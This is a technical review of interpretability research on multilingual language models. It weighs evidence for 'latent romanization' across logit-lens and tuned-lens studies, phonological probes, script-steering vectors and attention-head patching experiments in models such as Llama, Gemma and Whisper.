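Wendler and colleagues have some direct evidence that tokenization affects lens readings. For Chinese, they selected only words that Llama-2 represents as single tokens, then translated them into other languages, where many needed several tokens. The table shows the words they used for the repetition task and the lens readings.

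| Language | Words | Single-token words | Lens readings in the repetition task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 100% | Chinese rises together with English or faster |
| French | 56 | 55% | English rises first |
| German | 104 | 43% | English rises first |
| Russian | 115 | 13% | English rises first |
| Estonian | 99 | 1% | Estonian overtakes English in the intermediate layers |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English phase is weaker when a language has its own tokens. If a word has no single token, the lens cannot show it whole, and the closest match may be an English word with a similar meaning.

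Estonian, which Wendler and colleagues tested only on the smallest Llama-2 model, does not fit this explanation. Only one of its 99 words is a single token, yet in this task it behaves most like Chinese. This may be because Estonian uses Latin script, so the vocabulary contains many short tokens that can begin an Estonian word, and the count includes them. But the same is true of French and German, where English still rises first.

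The Chinese words also went through an English phase in the translation and cloze tasks, even though each word had its own token. Having a native token is therefore not enough to prevent an intermediate form. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the tokenizer, because the languages also differ in script, grammar and amount of training text.

### Token energy

Even with a perfect vocabulary, the lens would show only part of a hidden state. Any component of the state at right angles to all the token vectors (the rows of the unembedding matrix U) adds nothing to any logit, though later layers can still use it. Llama-2 has no such component because its token vectors together span the whole space, but they align only weakly with many directions.

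Wendler and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call token energy. If uₜ is the vector for token *t*, the squared token energy of a hidden state h is

E(h)² = meanₜ cos²(h, uₜ) / meanₛ,ₜ cos²(uₛ, uₜ)

The numerator measures how closely the state aligns with the token vectors on average, and the denominator measures how closely those vectors align with one another. An energy of 1 (100%) would mean that the state is as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

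When Llama-2 70B translated into Chinese, its token energy stayed at around 20% for the first 70 of its 80 layers, then rose to about 30% as the lens readings changed from English to Chinese. Between layers 41 and 70 the readings were already confident, with an entropy of 1 to 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. A confident reading can therefore come from a small part of the hidden state. Wendler and colleagues propose that the rest includes information about the context and the target language.

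A hidden state that the lens decodes as *aza* might likewise already encode that the output must be in Devanagari. The decoded token would then show that the decodable part of the state is closest to a Latin token, but not that the model has spelled the word in Latin letters and has yet to choose a script. Neither Saji and colleagues nor Gurgurov and colleagues report token energy for the layers where romanized tokens appear. These layers are close to the output, where energy was rising in Llama-2 70B, so the lens may miss less of the state there than in the middle layers.

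### What the tuned lens would hide

The ordinary logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information along the same directions as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to align with the output step. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned matrix Aₖ and vector bₖ for each layer. Leaving out normalization, its prediction is

pₖ = softmax(U(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

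Belrose and colleagues trained Aₖ and bₖ to make pₖ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The result had much less bias than the logit lens and worked on models where the logit lens had failed. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, for instance, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers. (An error of that kind would not produce Latin letters in a repetition prompt written entirely in Devanagari.)

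Wendler et al. and Saji et al. rejected the method because of this training target. If a hidden state lies near *aza* while the model is about to write a Devanagari character, training pushes the lens to show that character instead.

Later evidence supports them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The tuned lens tended to skip that step and show the final answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

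*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared both lenses on the same hidden states, along with a third method that doesn't use the vocabulary. The third method fits a statistical distribution to each language's hidden states and reports which distribution a new state resembles most. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens gave considerably more weight to English than the other two methods did.

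The tuned lens may have hidden English, but the logit lens may also have exaggerated it, since the method that doesn't use a vocabulary also found less English than the logit lens did. That method has its own bias, because the researchers fitted it to states labelled by the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that they cannot say which method is right without a known correct answer. Their experiment also cannot distinguish romanized Hindi from Hindi in Devanagari, because it groups the decoded text by language, regardless of script.

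In *Indic-TunedLens*, Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens for Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model for Indian languages. They trained it on text in ten Indian languages and English and tested it on 215 to 277 multiple-choice questions per language. Their "accuracy" is the share of positions at which the lens's top token matches the model's final prediction, so it doesn't measure correct answers to the questions.

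For most of the Indian languages, the logit lens scored below 0.02 in the first 15 layers and improved substantially only after layer 20. The tuned lens scored 0.11 for Telugu and 0.10 for Gujarati at layer 1, but only 0.03 to 0.06 in layers 5 to 20. Panchal and colleagues conclude that meaningful information is present from the first layers and that the logit lens fails to decode it.

A simpler explanation for the high score at layer 1 is that the hidden state there contains little beyond the current token, and a trained lens can learn which token usually comes next. The gain may therefore reflect what the lens has learned about Indian text as much as what the model has computed. Panchal and colleagues mention latent romanization but do not count romanized tokens. Their lens is poorly suited to finding any romanized forms that Sarvam-1 produces, because it is trained to output the final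 native token instead.

Belrose and colleagues also describe a simpler correction that learns only the vector bₖ for each layer. This constant shift could remove a general preference for certain tokens without learning a separate conversion for each word. Gurgurov and colleagues changed a model's output script by adding a fixed vector at each layer, so a correction trained only on Devanagari text might push every reading towards Devanagari. The training text would therefore still need to include several scripts.

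### Controls

Several experiments could distinguish romanization in the model from the effects of the measurement, but researchers have run only some of them, and few in full.

| Control | What it would test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without Latin letters | Whether Latin pieces carry over from the prompt | Saji and colleagues ran it for Hindi repetition, and romanized tokens still appeared |
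| Several thresholds | Whether the result depends on 0.1 | Saji and colleagues tried three values but plot results only for 0.1 |
| Pieces of mismatched words | Chance matches and lens bias | Neither romanization study reports it |
| Only pieces of three or more letters | The contribution of stray single letters | Neither romanization study reports it |
| Comparison with activation patching | Whether the lens shows changes at the right layers | *Language Defaults Before Content* did this for whole scripts, but not for romanized words |
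| The same model with different tokenizers | The effect of missing native tokens | Neither romanization study attempts it |

*Language Defaults Before Content* found that on English-to-Russian prompts, Cyrillic tokens held 0.05 to 0.10 of the lens probability through layer 23. Their share rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Patching mostly placed the changes at the same layers, so the lens appears to indicate reasonably well when a script emerges. This doesn't show that the Latin tokens at earlier layers spell Russian words.

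Researchers could apply the mismatched-word baseline to the lens readings they already have, but changing the tokenizer would require training new models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixes of languages and found that they form shared multilingual representations even without a dominant language in training. An equivalent experiment on romanization would keep the training text fixed and give one model whole-word Devanagari tokens and another only bytes. If romanized pieces appeared equally often in both models, missing native tokens could not be their cause.

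## Why would romanized spellings appear, and why not for Chinese?

Matches as long as *aza* and *adu* are unlikely to be due to chance, so something in training probably brings the hidden states for these words close to their Latin spellings. There are four main explanations, and neither romanization study was designed to distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training text contains both spellings, so the model links them | More romanization in languages that people often write in Latin letters |
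| The hidden state encodes sound, and Latin tokens are the nearest readable match | Romanization wherever the model has learned a word's pronunciation, even if Latin spellings are rare |
| The model settles on a word before it has spelled it out | More romanization in words of several tokens, at steps where the next piece is easy to predict |
| Latin tokens are better trained because most training text is in Latin script | Less romanization in languages with plentiful text, and in models trained on more native-script text |

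These explanations are compatible, and some depend on each other. Better-trained Latin tokens could explain why the lens returns Latin letters when the model writes باب ("door"), but not why it returns *ab* instead of the English word. For the lens to return *ab*, the model must also have linked the Arabic word to its Latin spelling or its sound.

### Romanized text in the training data

Models tend to develop similar hidden states for words that occur in similar contexts. If the training text contains both दरवाज़ा and *darwaza* in sentences about houses and keys, the two spellings could end up with similar hidden states.

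Web text includes romanized Hindi and Arabic, though the spelling varies. Keleg and colleagues cite a corpus of Algerian comments that contains 69 romanized forms of the phrase for "God willing". They also cite evidence that writers of Arabizi (romanized Arabic) spell consonants more consistently than vowels. If paired spellings cause latent romanization, the lens should return the expected consonants more reliably than the expected vowels, but the published counts do not separate consonants from vowels.

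The transliteration results fit this explanation. Hindi words in Cyrillic must be rare, so a model has little chance to learn directly that the Hindi word for "rain" is written бариш in Cyrillic. But Hindi and Russian both appear in Latin letters, so a model could learn how each language's usual script maps to Latin letters and connect the two through *barish*. Gurgurov and colleagues warn that languages whose romanized forms are rare in training text may behave differently.

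The published examples provide little evidence about such languages. Romanized tokens appear for Georgian, but the amount of romanized Georgian in the models' training text is unknown. The Amharic evidence is a single word, *muzika* ("music"), which many languages share. One of the pieces the lens returned, *muzy*, begins the Polish *muzyka* but does not occur in *muzika*.

A direct test would use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could count how often each word appears in Latin letters and check whether words that appear that way more often produce more romanized tokens.

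### Sound

If the hidden state encodes how a word sounds, *aza* may be the token closest to that sound. This would require the model to have learned something about pronunciation from text alone.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for such knowledge in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a vector, to identify the phonemes (distinct speech sounds) in English words. The probe's input was the word's embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer. It identified the phonemes correctly for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random embeddings.

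The probe also supplies a direction for each phoneme, which the researchers used to change the model's output. They asked for words that rhyme with a given word and replaced its embedding E with

E + c(μ − ξ)

where ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for a different vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. For *leet*, increasing c moved the predicted rhymes from the vowel of "feet" towards the vowel of "bet".

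McLaughlin and colleagues then used activation patching to find the components that carry this information. They compared prompts for words such as "clean" and "track" and measured how much each attention head affected the choice between their rhymes. Attention heads are components that move information between positions. One head in layer 12 had an average effect of 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two runs. The next highest was 0.19, and the mean was 0.002. They call the layer 12 head a "phoneme mover head" because it attends to the word to be rhymed and promotes similar-sounding tokens at the position where the model answers.

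All the words to be rhymed were English, so the study does not test how Llama writes a non-Latin script. But the head also promotes some tokens in other scripts, including an Arabic token pronounced *sh* for "plush", a Hindi token pronounced *een* for "clean", and a Japanese token pronounced *bu* for "grab". This resembles latent romanization in reverse, and it suggests that a sound can have readable matches outside the Latin script. The model could have learned these links from romanized text, so the result does not show whether they come from sound or from paired spellings.

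English spelling is also a guide to pronunciation, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting letters. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) addressed this problem using the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word's first sound. They trained a classifier on words like "apple" and "banana", whose first letter and first sound agree, and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It was right for all 41 exceptions in Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 in Gemma-3-1B. The distinction lay along a single direction in the embeddings. After they removed that direction, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

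To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee created 500 artificial tokens and varied only their position along it. As the position changed, the preferred article shifted from "a" to "an". The models had never encountered these tokens, so they could not have memorized an article for them.

Kim and Lee tested one non-Latin script, the Korean alphabet Hangul. Korean marks the object of a verb with the particle 을 after a consonant and 를 after a vowel. In EXAONE-4.0-1.2B, moving artificial tokens along a corresponding direction changed the particle. But Hangul shows a word's final consonant in writing, so the Korean test, unlike the English one, cannot separate sound from spelling. They also did not look for Latin tokens while the model wrote Hangul.

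Even the English direction may not represent sound itself. A model can learn that "hour" takes "an" from the phrase "an hour", without learning how either word sounds. When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an artificial noun began with a vowel sound, moving the noun along the same direction had only weak and inconsistent effects. This result fits a learned class of words that take "an" at least as well as it fits a general representation of pronunciation.

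A model that answers questions about sound poorly may still have the relevant information. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, attribute much of the difficulty to tokens whose boundaries do not match the sound structure of words.

### Words chosen before they are spelled

Hindi words often take more tokens than their English equivalents. Saji and colleagues suggest that latent romanization may help a model handle this difference. The model may have already selected the word दरवाज़ा when it still has several tokens left to write, and the romanized tokens could reflect that selection.

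Kim and Lee's experiments show that models can represent a word before they write it. At the position where a model chooses between "a" and "an", they trained a linear map to predict the model's final hidden state one step later. In late layers, the word after the article was among the top five tokens decoded from the predicted state in about 90% of cases. They kept only cases where the model's own top predictions matched the text, which favours a high score, but randomly chosen positions scored much lower under the same filter. Changing the sound-related part of the predicted state reversed the model's choice of article in roughly 84–90% of cases at the most effective layer.

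Saji and colleagues found that romanized tokens are least common at the first step, when the whole word remains. This counts against the idea that the tokens forecast the letters still to come, since they should then be most common at that step. Their account of the last step avoids this problem because it requires only that the model determine the next piece a few layers before it produces native script.

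An early decision does not explain why the spellings use Latin letters. Saji and colleagues cite earlier research that found language-specific neurons mostly in the first and last few layers. A prediction made before the last layers might therefore take a less language-specific form. They did not test this, and it is unclear why that form would be romanized Hindi rather than English.

### Better-trained Latin tokens

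A model trained mostly on Latin-script text has more practice predicting Latin tokens. Its output step may therefore recover Latin spellings from an intermediate hidden state more easily than native-script spellings.

Bayazit and colleagues decoded hidden states into tokens and found extra weight on English, which provides indirect support. The size of this effect varied with how multilingual the model was and how long it had trained. But they compared languages, so the result could reflect an advantage for English rather than for Latin letters in general.

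Romanized tokens also appeared in the Aya models, so multilingual training does not remove the effect. A stronger test would be to train several models on the same languages but vary the share of Latin-script text.

### The Chinese exception

Saji and colleagues found no latent romanization for Chinese in Gemma-2 or Mistral-7B, and suggested that the likely reasons were its logographic script and its relatively plentiful training data. They did not test either explanation. The other six languages they measured all have phonetic scripts and less training data than Chinese, so comparing them with Chinese cannot separate the effects of script and training data.

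Chinese has a standard romanization, pinyin, which spells 花 ("flower") as *huā*. If models represent the sounds of Chinese characters and have seen pinyin in training, both the sound and the paired-spelling explanations seem to predict that pinyin will appear in the later layers.

#### Models do represent Chinese sounds

In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B with 2,300 characters that each have one pronunciation. A Mandarin syllable consists of an optional initial consonant, a final (the rest of the syllable) and a tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probes scored 0.71 higher than controls with shuffled labels for initials and finals, and 0.48 higher for tones. Initials and finals became much easier to decode in deeper layers, while tone was already easy to decode from the embedding.

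Ji and colleagues also changed the output by steering. In one test, the prompt asked for a character with the same initial as one pronounced *jí*, and adding a vector for *l* made characters with the initial *l* more likely. In six such tests, 76–85% of the target characters not used to build the vector became more likely. Steering was much less effective for tone.

A model can therefore learn and use sounds even when the script is logographic. If sound alone were enough to produce romanized tokens, pinyin should appear. But this argument combines results from different models, and Ji and colleagues' steering prompts asked explicitly about pronunciation. Sound was harder to decode when the prompt asked about meaning, and translation may be more like asking about meaning. A fair test would measure sounds and romanized tokens in the same model during the same translation.

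#### Models differ in how well they know pinyin

In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) asked models to write the pinyin for 5,345 characters, and the models generally outperformed human participants. Results varied much more on nonsense strings made from homophones of four-character idioms. Qwen3-8B wrote the correct pinyin for 95.6% of the strings and Llama-3.2-3B for only 4.9%, although Llama reached 69% on words taken from puns. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested Gemma-2 or Mistral-7B. If those models are as poor at pinyin as Llama-3.2-3B, the absence of pinyin from their hidden layers is less surprising.

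The type of romanized text may also matter. Hindi speakers write whole messages in Latin letters, whereas Chinese speakers mostly use pinyin to show pronunciation or to type characters, with software replacing the pinyin. A model could therefore encounter pinyin often but rarely have to continue a conversation in it. This would reconcile the paired-spelling explanation with the Chinese result, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of text.

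Yue and colleagues propose that models connect homophones through a "sound layer". One of their tasks gives a nonsense string, such as 仁截帝聆, and asks for the idiom with the same pronunciation (人杰地灵, *rén jié dì líng*). Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B recovered only 15.2% of the idioms. When the researchers split the task in two, the model converted 95.6% of the strings to pinyin and 82.6% of the pinyin spellings to idioms, so the two steps together should succeed about 79% of the time.

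This shows that pinyin helps when Qwen3-8B writes it out, but not that pinyin appears in the hidden layers. The model's direct answers are correct only 15.2% of the time, which suggests that it doesn't appear there. If the model converted the string to pinyin internally as reliably as it does in writing, that score should be much higher.

#### Pinyin may be a poor intermediate form

Many Chinese words share a pronunciation. *Quán lì*, for example, can mean "with full effort", "rights" or "power". *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) trained separate tokenizers on Chinese Wikipedia in characters and in pinyin with tone marks. Of the roughly 40,400 tokens in the character vocabulary that had a counterpart in the pinyin vocabulary, 21% shared it with at least one other token, and as many as 41 tokens shared a single counterpart.

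Pinyin also does not clearly shorten the text. In the main experiment, pinyin text needed about 10% more tokens than text in Chinese characters, but it needed 2% to 13% fewer when Zheng and Zhou built the vocabularies from whole characters and syllables.

They also trained small language models on each version. Even with the same amount of source text, the pinyin models predicted new text less accurately than the character models (a perplexity per character of 10.36 against 9.14, where lower is better). The pinyin models chose correctly between words with similar pronunciations 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the character models.

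Pinyin was the only romanization of Chinese available to these models. It is ambiguous, since *quán lì* can mean "power" or "rights", but a hidden state could encode the spelling together with the intended meaning. The ambiguity would therefore make pinyin less useful without preventing a model from using it internally. Romanized Arabic is also ambiguous, and pieces of it still appear.

#### Chinese words may be too short to show the effect

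The Chinese exception may have a simpler cause. In the other languages, romanized tokens are almost absent at the first step of a word and become common only later. A Chinese word that is a single token has no later steps, so it would produce almost no romanized tokens even if Gemma-2 processed Chinese exactly as it processes Hindi.

Saji and colleagues reused a word list whose Chinese words are all single tokens in Llama-2, but they do not report how many tokens their Chinese words take in Gemma-2 or Mistral-7B. Comparing Chinese and Hindi words with the same number of tokens would show how much of the difference comes from token count.

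The search may also have missed some pinyin. Saji and colleagues used the program pypinyin, which can write syllables with or without tone marks, and they do not specify which they chose. If they kept the marks, the candidates for 花 at the first step would include *h*, *hu* and *huā* but not plain *hua*, so the search would not count the unmarked spelling if a model produced it.

Better-trained Latin tokens cannot alone explain why Chinese is an exception, because English words still appeared in Llama-2's intermediate layers when it translated into Chinese. Plentiful Chinese text may have made Chinese tokens easier to predict, but it did not keep Latin letters out of those layers, where only pinyin seems to be missing.

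### Which languages could separate the explanations?

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a count of romanized tokens for Japanese or Korean. Gurgurov and colleagues included Japanese only when they tested whether attention heads control the output script. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* has the closest result for Japanese, finding high probabilities for Japanese tokens from the early layers onward. In CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, the tokens seemed to be mostly Japanese, while Qwen-3 and Swallow also produced many Chinese ones. The study did not look for romanized Japanese.

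Japanese would be a good test because the same word can have both a logographic and a phonetic spelling. "Flower" can be written 花 or はな, and both are *hana* in Latin letters. If logographic characters prevent latent romanization, *hana* should appear before はな but not before 花. If plentiful data prevents it, *hana* should not appear before either spelling. The two spellings would need the same number of tokens for a fair comparison.

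Korean could help test whether romanized tokens appear because a script represents sounds or because the training text contains the same words in both spellings. Hangul represents sounds, but Koreans seldom write whole messages in Latin letters. If the training text really contains little romanized Korean, frequent romanized tokens would favour the sound explanation, and their absence would favour the paired-spelling explanation.

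Saji and colleagues did not measure Russian, which would test their two suggested reasons for the Chinese result because it has plentiful training data but an alphabetic script. If romanized tokens were common in Russian, that would show that plentiful data alone does not prevent them.

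## Does the model need the romanized form to write in the native script?

Saji and colleagues propose that romanization "serves as a bridge" between a model's concepts and its native-script output. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which can reveal a signal even if no later layer uses it. A model might produce traces of *phool* before it writes फूल ("flower") and still write फूल correctly without them.

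Testing the bridge claim requires changing a model's hidden states and checking whether its output changes. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues changed hidden states to control the output script in four models (Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, and Aya-Expanse 8B and 32B). They could reliably make a model switch scripts, but they never removed the romanized spelling while the model was writing in the native script.

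### Where the two scripts separate

Gurgurov and colleagues began by measuring how well each layer separates the two written forms of Hindi and of Arabic. They used three measures:

- the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the script from a hidden state
- the similarity between hidden states for the same language
- the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside each group

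For a single dimension, with mean μ and variance σ² for Latin (L) and native (N) text, the Fisher ratio is

F = (μ_L − μ_N)² / (σ_L² + σ_N²)

In the Llama models, all three measures show the scripts separating mainly in the later layers. In the Aya models, the probe is already accurate at most layers, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The other two measures again show the separation in the later layers.

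The Aya probe may succeed early simply because native and romanized versions of a sentence share almost no tokens, so the input alone reveals the script. The late rise in the Fisher ratio is more informative because it shows that script accounts for more of the difference between hidden states as the model gets closer to producing letters.

### Steering a model into another script

If m_L and m_N are a layer's mean hidden states for romanized and native text, the steering vector and its use are

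v = (m_L − m_N) / ‖m_L − m_N‖

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. Too strong a push could ruin the text, so Gurgurov and colleagues tried several values and had another model, Qwen3-8B, score the output's relevance and coherence from 0 to 2. They report that the text changes script but largely keeps its meaning.

The vector also works on scripts that weren't used to build it, but only in one direction. Adding it changes output in those scripts to Latin, but subtracting it from Latin output produces a variety of non-Latin scripts.

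Gurgurov and colleagues count this asymmetry as evidence that Latin has a special status in these models. Some of the asymmetry may come from the comparison itself, since Latin is one script and "not Latin" covers dozens. If the vector mainly encodes whether text is Latin, adding it specifies which script to write, while subtracting it only rules out Latin. A fairer test would be to build a vector for another script, such as Cyrillic, and check whether it moves Hindi, Greek and Italian into Cyrillic equally well.

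### The same test in a speech model

*Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Whisper, a speech recognition model. Whisper's encoder processes the audio and its decoder writes the transcript. For each recording, the researchers prompted the decoder once in each script. They averaged its hidden states over ten recordings per script, took the difference between the averages, and added a multiple of that difference at every decoder layer.

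The table gives results for vectors that the researchers applied to new languages without adapting them. The romanization vector came from Serbian. The scores measure how closely the letters match the output of transliteration software, and 100% is an exact match. Without steering, no language scored above 2%.

| Spoken language | Into Latin | Into Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 69% | 19% |
| Russian | 67% | already Cyrillic |
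| Greek | 53% | 15% |
| Japanese | 28% | 5% |
| Korean | 20% | 6% |
| Italian | already Latin | 43% |

A direction towards Cyrillic therefore exists, but it generalizes much less well than the direction towards Latin. This is evidence that Latin has a special role in Whisper, and Shim and colleagues note that most of Whisper's training data is in Latin script.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. The software converts the Italian *che* to цхе in Cyrillic. Whisper wrote ке, which is closer to the Italian pronunciation, but it still lost marks. For some languages, the software also had to romanize the text before converting it to Cyrillic, which added a second source of error.

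Script vectors need very little data. In the large-v2 version of Whisper, a vector from a single pair of Serbian transcripts gave a Cyrillic score of 94%, the same as a vector from ten recordings per script. Prompting in Cyrillic gave 77%, and using no prompt gave 30%.

Shim and colleagues also found that a probe could separate scripts at every decoder layer, including the first, whereas in the text models separation comes late. But they averaged each hidden state over a transcript that was already in one script, so the probe could separate the scripts at the first layer because that layer was processing their tokens.

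Whisper's romanized output tends to follow pronunciation. For the Korean 갖추고 있다, romanization software gives *gajcugo issda*, while the steered Whisper model writes *gachugo itda*, which is closer to the spoken form. This is less surprising in a model that starts from audio than in a text model, and it does not indicate that a text model represents the sound of a word before writing it.

The Latin direction produced some English. In the romanized Korean, the loanwords for "internet" and "communication" appeared in English spelling, and the Japanese output contained "victoria harbour" instead of a phonetic version of the name.

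### Which attention heads control script

Steering alters a whole hidden state, so it does not reveal which parts of the model control the script. Gurgurov and colleagues looked for those parts among the attention heads. They measured the model's preference for native script as log-odds:

D = log(P(native-script tokens) / P(Latin-script tokens))

They ran a prompt in one script, replaced one head's output with its output for the same prompt in the other script, and recorded the change in D. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by the result.

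When the researchers patched activations from Hindi in Devanagari into a run of Llama-3.1 8B on romanized Hindi, five attention heads stood out and most others had almost no effect. Two of the five are in layer 30 of the 32-layer model, and the others are in layers 20, 24 and 26. Patching in the opposite direction had much smaller effects, and no head dominated. The colour scales of the two plots end at 2 and 0.3, which correspond to multiplying the odds by about 7.4 and 1.35 if the scales use natural logarithms.

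Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that a compact "gate" produces non-Latin script, while Latin script comes from small contributions across the model. But their caption for the Arabic results in the same model describes the reverse, with concentrated effects from native to Latin script and diffuse effects from Latin to native. The caption may be mislabelled, but if it is correct, the asymmetry does not hold for both languages.

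#### Switching Hindi between scripts

A change in log-odds may not change the text the model writes, so the researchers had it generate 60 tokens for each of 70 prompts that they had not used to find the heads. In some runs they patched the top five heads only at the first generated token, and in others at every token. They also tried setting the outputs of the top ten heads to zero.

| Intervention | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
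|---|---|---|
| Patch five heads at the first token | 36% | 4% |
| Patch five heads at every token | 100% | 77% |
| Set ten heads to zero | 0% | 20% |
| Patch five random or five lowest-ranked heads | 0% | 0% |

The results for the random heads show that not every disturbance of this size changes the script. The difference between the first two rows indicates that the model keeps determining the script throughout the text, since the effect of a single push at the start often doesn't last.

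Patching the top two or three heads, or any pair from the top five, mostly failed. The heads in layers 20 and 24 both had to be patched along with the other three. This counts against Gurgurov and colleagues' description of the gate as "compact but redundant". The zeroing result is better evidence of redundancy, because 80% of the Devanagari outputs stayed in native script when the top ten heads were zeroed.

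The researchers explain the 100% and 77% by suggesting that patching towards Latin removes a native-script signal without inserting a Latin one. If so, setting ten heads to zero should work at least as well as patching five, but it flipped only 20% of outputs. The heads' activations from the romanized run therefore probably carry something that favours Latin, or are at least more effective than zeros.

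#### Other languages and larger models

The heads that Gurgurov and colleagues found separately for Hindi and Arabic overlap heavily. Heads from either language also changed the script in most tests on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, while random heads rarely did. Patching towards Latin script transferred less reliably than patching towards native script, but it worked better with more heads.

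The heads were chosen using Hindi or Arabic, but the activations came from native and romanized prompts in each new language. A successful patch into Greek, for example, used Greek activations. The same heads therefore take part in writing several scripts, but their output may differ from script to script.

Thai was an exception because patching changed the script in only one direction. Patching the top ten Arabic heads turned a romanized Thai answer into Thai script, but when the model described the mountain Doi Inthanon in Thai script, patching the same heads left the text in Thai script.

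Llama-3.1 70B also gave weaker results. Gurgurov and colleagues patched ten heads, and they suggest that control of script is spread over more heads than that in larger models. This is plausible, because ten heads are about 1% of the heads in the 8B model but 0.2% of those in the 70B model. Patching a similar share of heads in both models would test the explanation.

### When the language changes too

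If these heads control only script, patching should change the script and keep the language. It did in the Russian example, where the prompt asked for a short poem and the patched model wrote romanized Russian about a dream like a star in the night.

In the Marathi example, the language changed as well as the script. The prompt asked in Devanagari for a short story, and the unpatched model began one in Marathi about a small bird on a huge tree. After patching, the model wrote about a boy named Ravi, in Latin letters and largely in Hindi. The text uses the Hindi *tha* for "was", where Marathi would use *hota*.

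The Hindi may come from the patched activations, which were taken from a run on the romanized Marathi prompt *Mala ek chhoti gosht sanga* ("tell me a short story"). Without patching, the model answered this prompt in romanized Hindi and seems to have misunderstood it. *Gosht* means "story" in Marathi but "meat" in Hindi, and the answer mentions five or six ingredients. Patching that run towards Devanagari also changed the language of the answer, this time from Hindi to Marathi.

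These heads may therefore carry information about language as well as script, at least when the two go together in the training text. Counting the characters in the output would not show this, because romanized Marathi, romanized Hindi and English all use Latin letters. A more complete score would record both the script and the language of each output.

### Is Latin script the default?

Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin is a "privileged substrate", and they cite the zeroing experiment as evidence that models fall back on it. In that experiment, 20% of 70 prompts is 14 outputs in one direction, compared with none in the other. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, so Llama-3.1 8B seems to lean towards Latin when these heads are zeroed.

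It is less clear what the model writes instead, because the researchers give the script of the 14 outputs but not their language. If the outputs are romanized Hindi, the model kept the language and lost only the native script, as the substrate hypothesis predicts. If they are English, the model may have lost track of which language to write in, and used Latin letters because English is written in them. Reading the 14 outputs would show which language they are in.

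Similar experiments make English a serious possibility. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads that identify the target language of a translation. They then zeroed 1% of the heads in Gemma-3 12B, chosen this way. When translating out of English, the model no longer kept to the target language and often mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English, but the translations were worse. Zeroing the same number of random heads did not have these effects.

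Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to training dominated by English, which makes English the default that these heads have to override. A default towards Latin letters would not explain why a model needs special heads to write French, and five of their ten non-English languages (French, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof) use Latin script. However, they report averages over all ten, so the size of the effect for these five alone is unclear.

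In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, to name shapes in pictures. Setting 16 language heads to zero turned 99.6% of German answers and 88.4% of French answers into English. Even setting 64 to zero turned none of the Chinese answers into English. Zeroing random heads never produced English.

German and French answers are already in Latin script, so their shift must be towards English. The Chinese answers stayed in Chinese, which is evidence against a universal Latin default. Qwen's training data includes a large amount of Chinese text, and a model's default may be whatever was most common in its training. *The Latin Substrate* tested no model trained mostly on text in a non-Latin script, so it cannot distinguish a default to Latin script from a default to the most common script.

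Setting a component to zero is also a crude way to remove its influence, since zero may be far from the component's normal output. When Gandikota and colleagues instead set the 16 heads to their average output for English prompts, every answer switched to English, including the Chinese ones. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), setting language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1 8B to 0 did not have the required effect, and the researchers had to use −1. In Mistral-Nemo they needed −2.5. The true tendency to fall back could therefore be stronger or weaker than 20%.

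On balance, the interventions support the modest claim that Llama-3.1 8B depends less on a few identifiable heads when it writes Latin script than when it writes Devanagari. The word "substrate" implies the stronger claim that the model builds native text on top of a Latin form.

### Two routes to फूल

The results so far fit two different accounts of how a model writes फूल. In one, the romanized spelling is a necessary step:

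word → *phool* → फूल

In the other, the model derives both spellings from the same internal representation of the word, and the heads that control script determine which one it writes:

word → *phool* or फूल

In the second account, the lens could still show *phool* first if Latin tokens become readable earlier, and the patching results would look the same. Changing the heads would switch the output between two available spellings. Zeroing them could favour the Latin spelling because it had the higher score, even though the native spelling never depended on it.

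The position of the heads also does not show whether the model needs the romanized form. All five are in the upper half of the network, and two are in the second-to-last layer if the numbering starts at zero. A late head could trigger the conversion of *phool* into फूल, or it could select फूल from two finished candidates.

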